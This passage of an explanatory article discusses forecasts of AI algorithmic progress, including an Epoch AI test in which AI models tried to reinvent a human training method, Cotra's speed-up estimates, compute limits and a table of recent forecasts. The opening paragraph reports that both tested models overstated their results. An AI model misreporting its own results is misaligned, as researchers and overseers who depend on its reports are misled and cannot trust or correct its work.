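The model above assumes that AI can replace human researchers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a test of whether two AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but didn't fully solve the task.

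This is good evidence that the two models couldn't replace human researchers on that problem. It is weaker evidence of how much the models help researchers who choose the ideas themselves. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this help is already substantial.

Cotra used that assessment to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. If training compute and algorithms had contributed equally, and training compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. If experiment compute matters as much as labour, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4x to 9x.

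Because good ideas also get harder to find, she raises her estimate to about 10x. Anthropic staff informally report about 12x. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because both figures are very rough.

### Limits

The training compute needed to match a given model can't keep falling 10x per year for a decade if the new model has to do everything the original can. At that rate, training a model as good as Grok 4 would take 5 × 10^16 FLOP in ten years, less than two minutes of work for one H100. By the 6ND formula, that is enough to train 10 million parameters on about 800 million tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, the model would fit in a 20-megabyte file, far too small to hold all the facts that a model like Grok 4 can recall. At 3x per year, the requirement would be about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, which isn't obviously impossible.

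Another approach is to ask how much more efficient AI could become than the human brain. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses an estimate based on the Chinchilla scaling law, in which an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's learns for a million years. James Tillman, a Forethought researcher, doubts this estimate because the law came from experiments on ordinary transformers, and such a small brain with so much experience is far outside their range.

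Arguments from limits can rule out some very fast long-term forecasts, but they don't yet give a useful estimate for the next few years.

### Recent forecasts

The forecasts in the table differ mainly in what they assume about compute and AI's contribution to research.

| Date | Forecast | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Whitfill and colleagues: one-month tasks at 80% reliability arrive seven years later than the trend suggests | Algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does |
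| February 2026 | Ho, for Epoch AI: about a 15% chance of 100,000x software progress in one year | AI has automated AI research, but compute remains a bottleneck |
| November 2026 | Cotra: superintelligence within a year, as a naive extrapolation | AI's acceleration of research compounds |
| November 2026 | Pachocki: rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027 | AI contributes to the discoveries |

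Pachocki's forecast is more cautious than some of the coverage suggests. Kanchwala reports it in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* under a headline warning of major breakthroughs "by 2027". According to overfeed.news, the forecast originally said that OpenAI "could conceivably" see an avalanche of fundamental advances as early as 2027.

Pachocki also expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2026, but almost three years at the earlier rate. The timing therefore depends heavily on whether the recent acceleration lasts.

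### How well have past forecasts done?

The best-known example is Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, which used comparisons with the brain to estimate when developers could afford to train transformative AI. Its median date was around 2050. The blogger Scott Alexander, cited in Epoch AI's newsletter, argues that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. By early 2026, her estimate had probably moved to the 2030s. It is too early to check the date, but the rate of algorithmic progress she assumed looks too low.

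Extrapolating simple trends has also underestimated recent progress. If METR's time horizons grew for two years at the faster rate seen since 2023, a forecast that extended the 2019–2025 trend would be too low by a factor of 3.6. Some of that gap could come from compute rather than algorithms.

Forecasts of algorithmic progress itself are much harder to score. Even after the year is over, current methods may not be precise enough to show whether Scher's 20x or the critic's 13x was closer.
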